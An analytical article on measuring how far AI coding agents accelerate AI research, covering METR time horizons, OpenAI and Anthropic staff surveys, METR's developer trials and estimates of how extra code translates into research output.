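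Ambiguous or impossible assignments can also greatly shorten a measured horizon, especially at 80% success. Suppose 15% of assignments fail whatever the agent does. To reach 80% overall, the agent must succeed at 94% of the rest. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example of METR's method, this cuts the 80% horizon to a fifth of what it would be if every task were possible. Naam's adjustment is meant to allow for this, and he argues that the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions. The correct size of the adjustment is hard to know because it is hard to tell an impossible task from one that was too difficult for the agent.

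OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks can be used to roughly check the claim that growth is slow. METR's formula gives the following horizons if 2.8 hours represents the length of tasks in the shorter group and 5.7 hours the length of those in the longer group. These horizons don't account for impossible tasks, so the October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes only by coincidence.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
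|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to the pace of recent benchmark estimates, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Both results come from the same four success rates. Agents improved most on the long tasks, so their success rate now falls less steeply as tasks get longer. This flatter curve puts the 80% horizon at much shorter tasks than the 50% horizon.

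The 80% result is fragile because it requires extending the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. If October's success rate for the longer group were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would change by only about five minutes. Naam works with more of OpenAI's data, but any estimate at 80% is sensitive to failures mostly unrelated to task length. If a fixed share of assignments fails because the request is unclear or a tool breaks, the 80% horizon can stay short even as the models improve a lot.

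Naam's claim about the level is therefore well supported. A benchmark horizon of nine hours does not show that an agent can be left alone with a day's research. His claim about growth holds for someone who needs reliable results without checking them, but the same data show rapid improvement for someone who can easily discard failures.

### What staff would give up to keep their agents

Companies also ask their employees how much AI helps. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

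Such answers are more informative than answers to a general question about productivity because staff specify what they would give up to keep the agents, and a simple model can convert that into a speed-up. If progress were proportional to headcount, a team that lost 40% of its people would work at 0.6 times its usual rate, so agents worth that loss would have to make the team 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as fast. But research also needs computing power, and if progress depends equally on people and computing power, as in the √(*LE*) formula, losing 40% of the people slows the team only to √0.6, or 0.77, of its usual rate. The agents are then worth a factor of 1.29. By the same formula, giving up 30% of the computing power implies a factor of 1.20.

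These factors are well below two, although answers about a hypothetical trade could be wrong in either direction. Respondents may have imagined losing their least productive colleagues, which would make 40% of headcount a smaller loss than it seems. They have also reorganised their work around agents and might need weeks to readjust without them, which would make them willing to give up more to keep them.

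In a smaller poll at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the company's latest internal model than a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The preference is clear among those who answered, but it doesn't show how much faster the work goes.

Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that its models could not automate research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. It recommended larger surveys with more detailed answer options, but warned that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get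 accurate answers to such questions.

### METR's trial with software developers

That earlier research included a randomised trial in 2025, in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. If developers had chosen for themselves, they might have used AI mainly on easy tasks, making it look helpful even if it had no effect.

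The developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they thought it had made them about 20% faster. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, this means they needed about 120 minutes with it but believed they had needed about 80, underestimating their time by a third.

The trial is strong evidence that people can misjudge whether AI tools speed them up or slow them down. It is not strong evidence that current agents slow developers down, because the models dated from early 2025 and developers who know a project very well have less to gain from help. It would also be wrong to correct every later survey by the same factor, because people with more practice may judge the tools' effect more accurately.

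METR got a different result when it repeated the experiment with newer models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. It adds that the method has become unreliable because some developers, expecting AI to help, refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study.

For example, suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would make five of them four times as fast and the other five 1.1 times as fast. If the developer keeps the first five out of the trial to be sure of having AI for them, the trial would measure a speed-up of 1.1. Over all ten tasks, AI would cut the total time from 10 units to 5.8, a speed-up of 1.7. METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than in the raw data.

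Developers now also run several agents at once, so the time from start to finish no longer measures the effort a task takes. A developer who runs two hour-long tasks at the same time may spend only one hour on both. METR has begun to look at alternatives, such as using AI to analyse transcripts of coding sessions. This avoids forbidding developers to use AI, but it requires an estimate of how long the work would have taken without it, which OpenAI also has to estimate for its success rates.

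### Why faster coding need not mean equally faster progress

Even a correct measure of how much AI speeds up coding would not be enough to determine how much it speeds up research. Suppose a project takes five hours of coding and five of other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast. If coding took no time, the project would still take five hours, so faster coding alone could at most double its speed.

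Kwa estimates the gain in research output from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person, assuming that coding originally took half of a researcher's time. If every project needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, people could finish at most twice as many projects, so code output could at most have doubled. The eightfold rise therefore means that staff write more code for each unit of other work, for instance by trying more versions of an idea. Kwa also assumes that each extra line adds less than the one before. Under these assumptions, a researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

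The result barely depends on how easily code can replace other work, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly. If code is a poor substitute, coding must have become far faster to produce eight times as much code, and researchers spend the time saved on other work. If code is a good substitute, a smaller gain in coding speed can produce the same rise, because researchers spend more of their time on code.

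The estimate's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is still worth as much. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Staff may also write code that is barely useful because writing it now takes so little effort. One of Kwa's colleagues suggests that the code could be 1.5 times as wordy and that half of it could have very low value. The table shows how such corrections affect the estimate. The last column uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, with exponents of 0.55 for research labour and 0.45 for computing power, and holds computing power constant.

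| Assumption about the extra code | Increase in equivalent code | Researcher output | Overall pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| As concise and useful as before | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4× | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| 1.5 times as wordy, half of it nearly worthless | 2.7× | 1.6× | 1.3× |

Even the most favourable row shows less than a twofold acceleration. The calculation leaves out help with work other than coding, which would raise all three results, but it shows how an eightfold rise in code can correspond to a modest change in the pace of research.

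OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also had far more computing power, so agents alone do not explain the increase. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who make a similar point about Anthropic. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the company's acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much came from AI, whereas METR judged that AI probably accounted for most of it.

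The use of agents has grown much faster than any measure of their results. By October, OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher's daily use would cost $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September, although EconoTimes notes that switching to more expensive models can raise that figure without any extra work. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two indices use different benchmarks, so this small difference may not be real. The 16.4-point average also covers many months before agent use surged, and any benefit from October's agents would appear only in models that OpenAI finishes training later.
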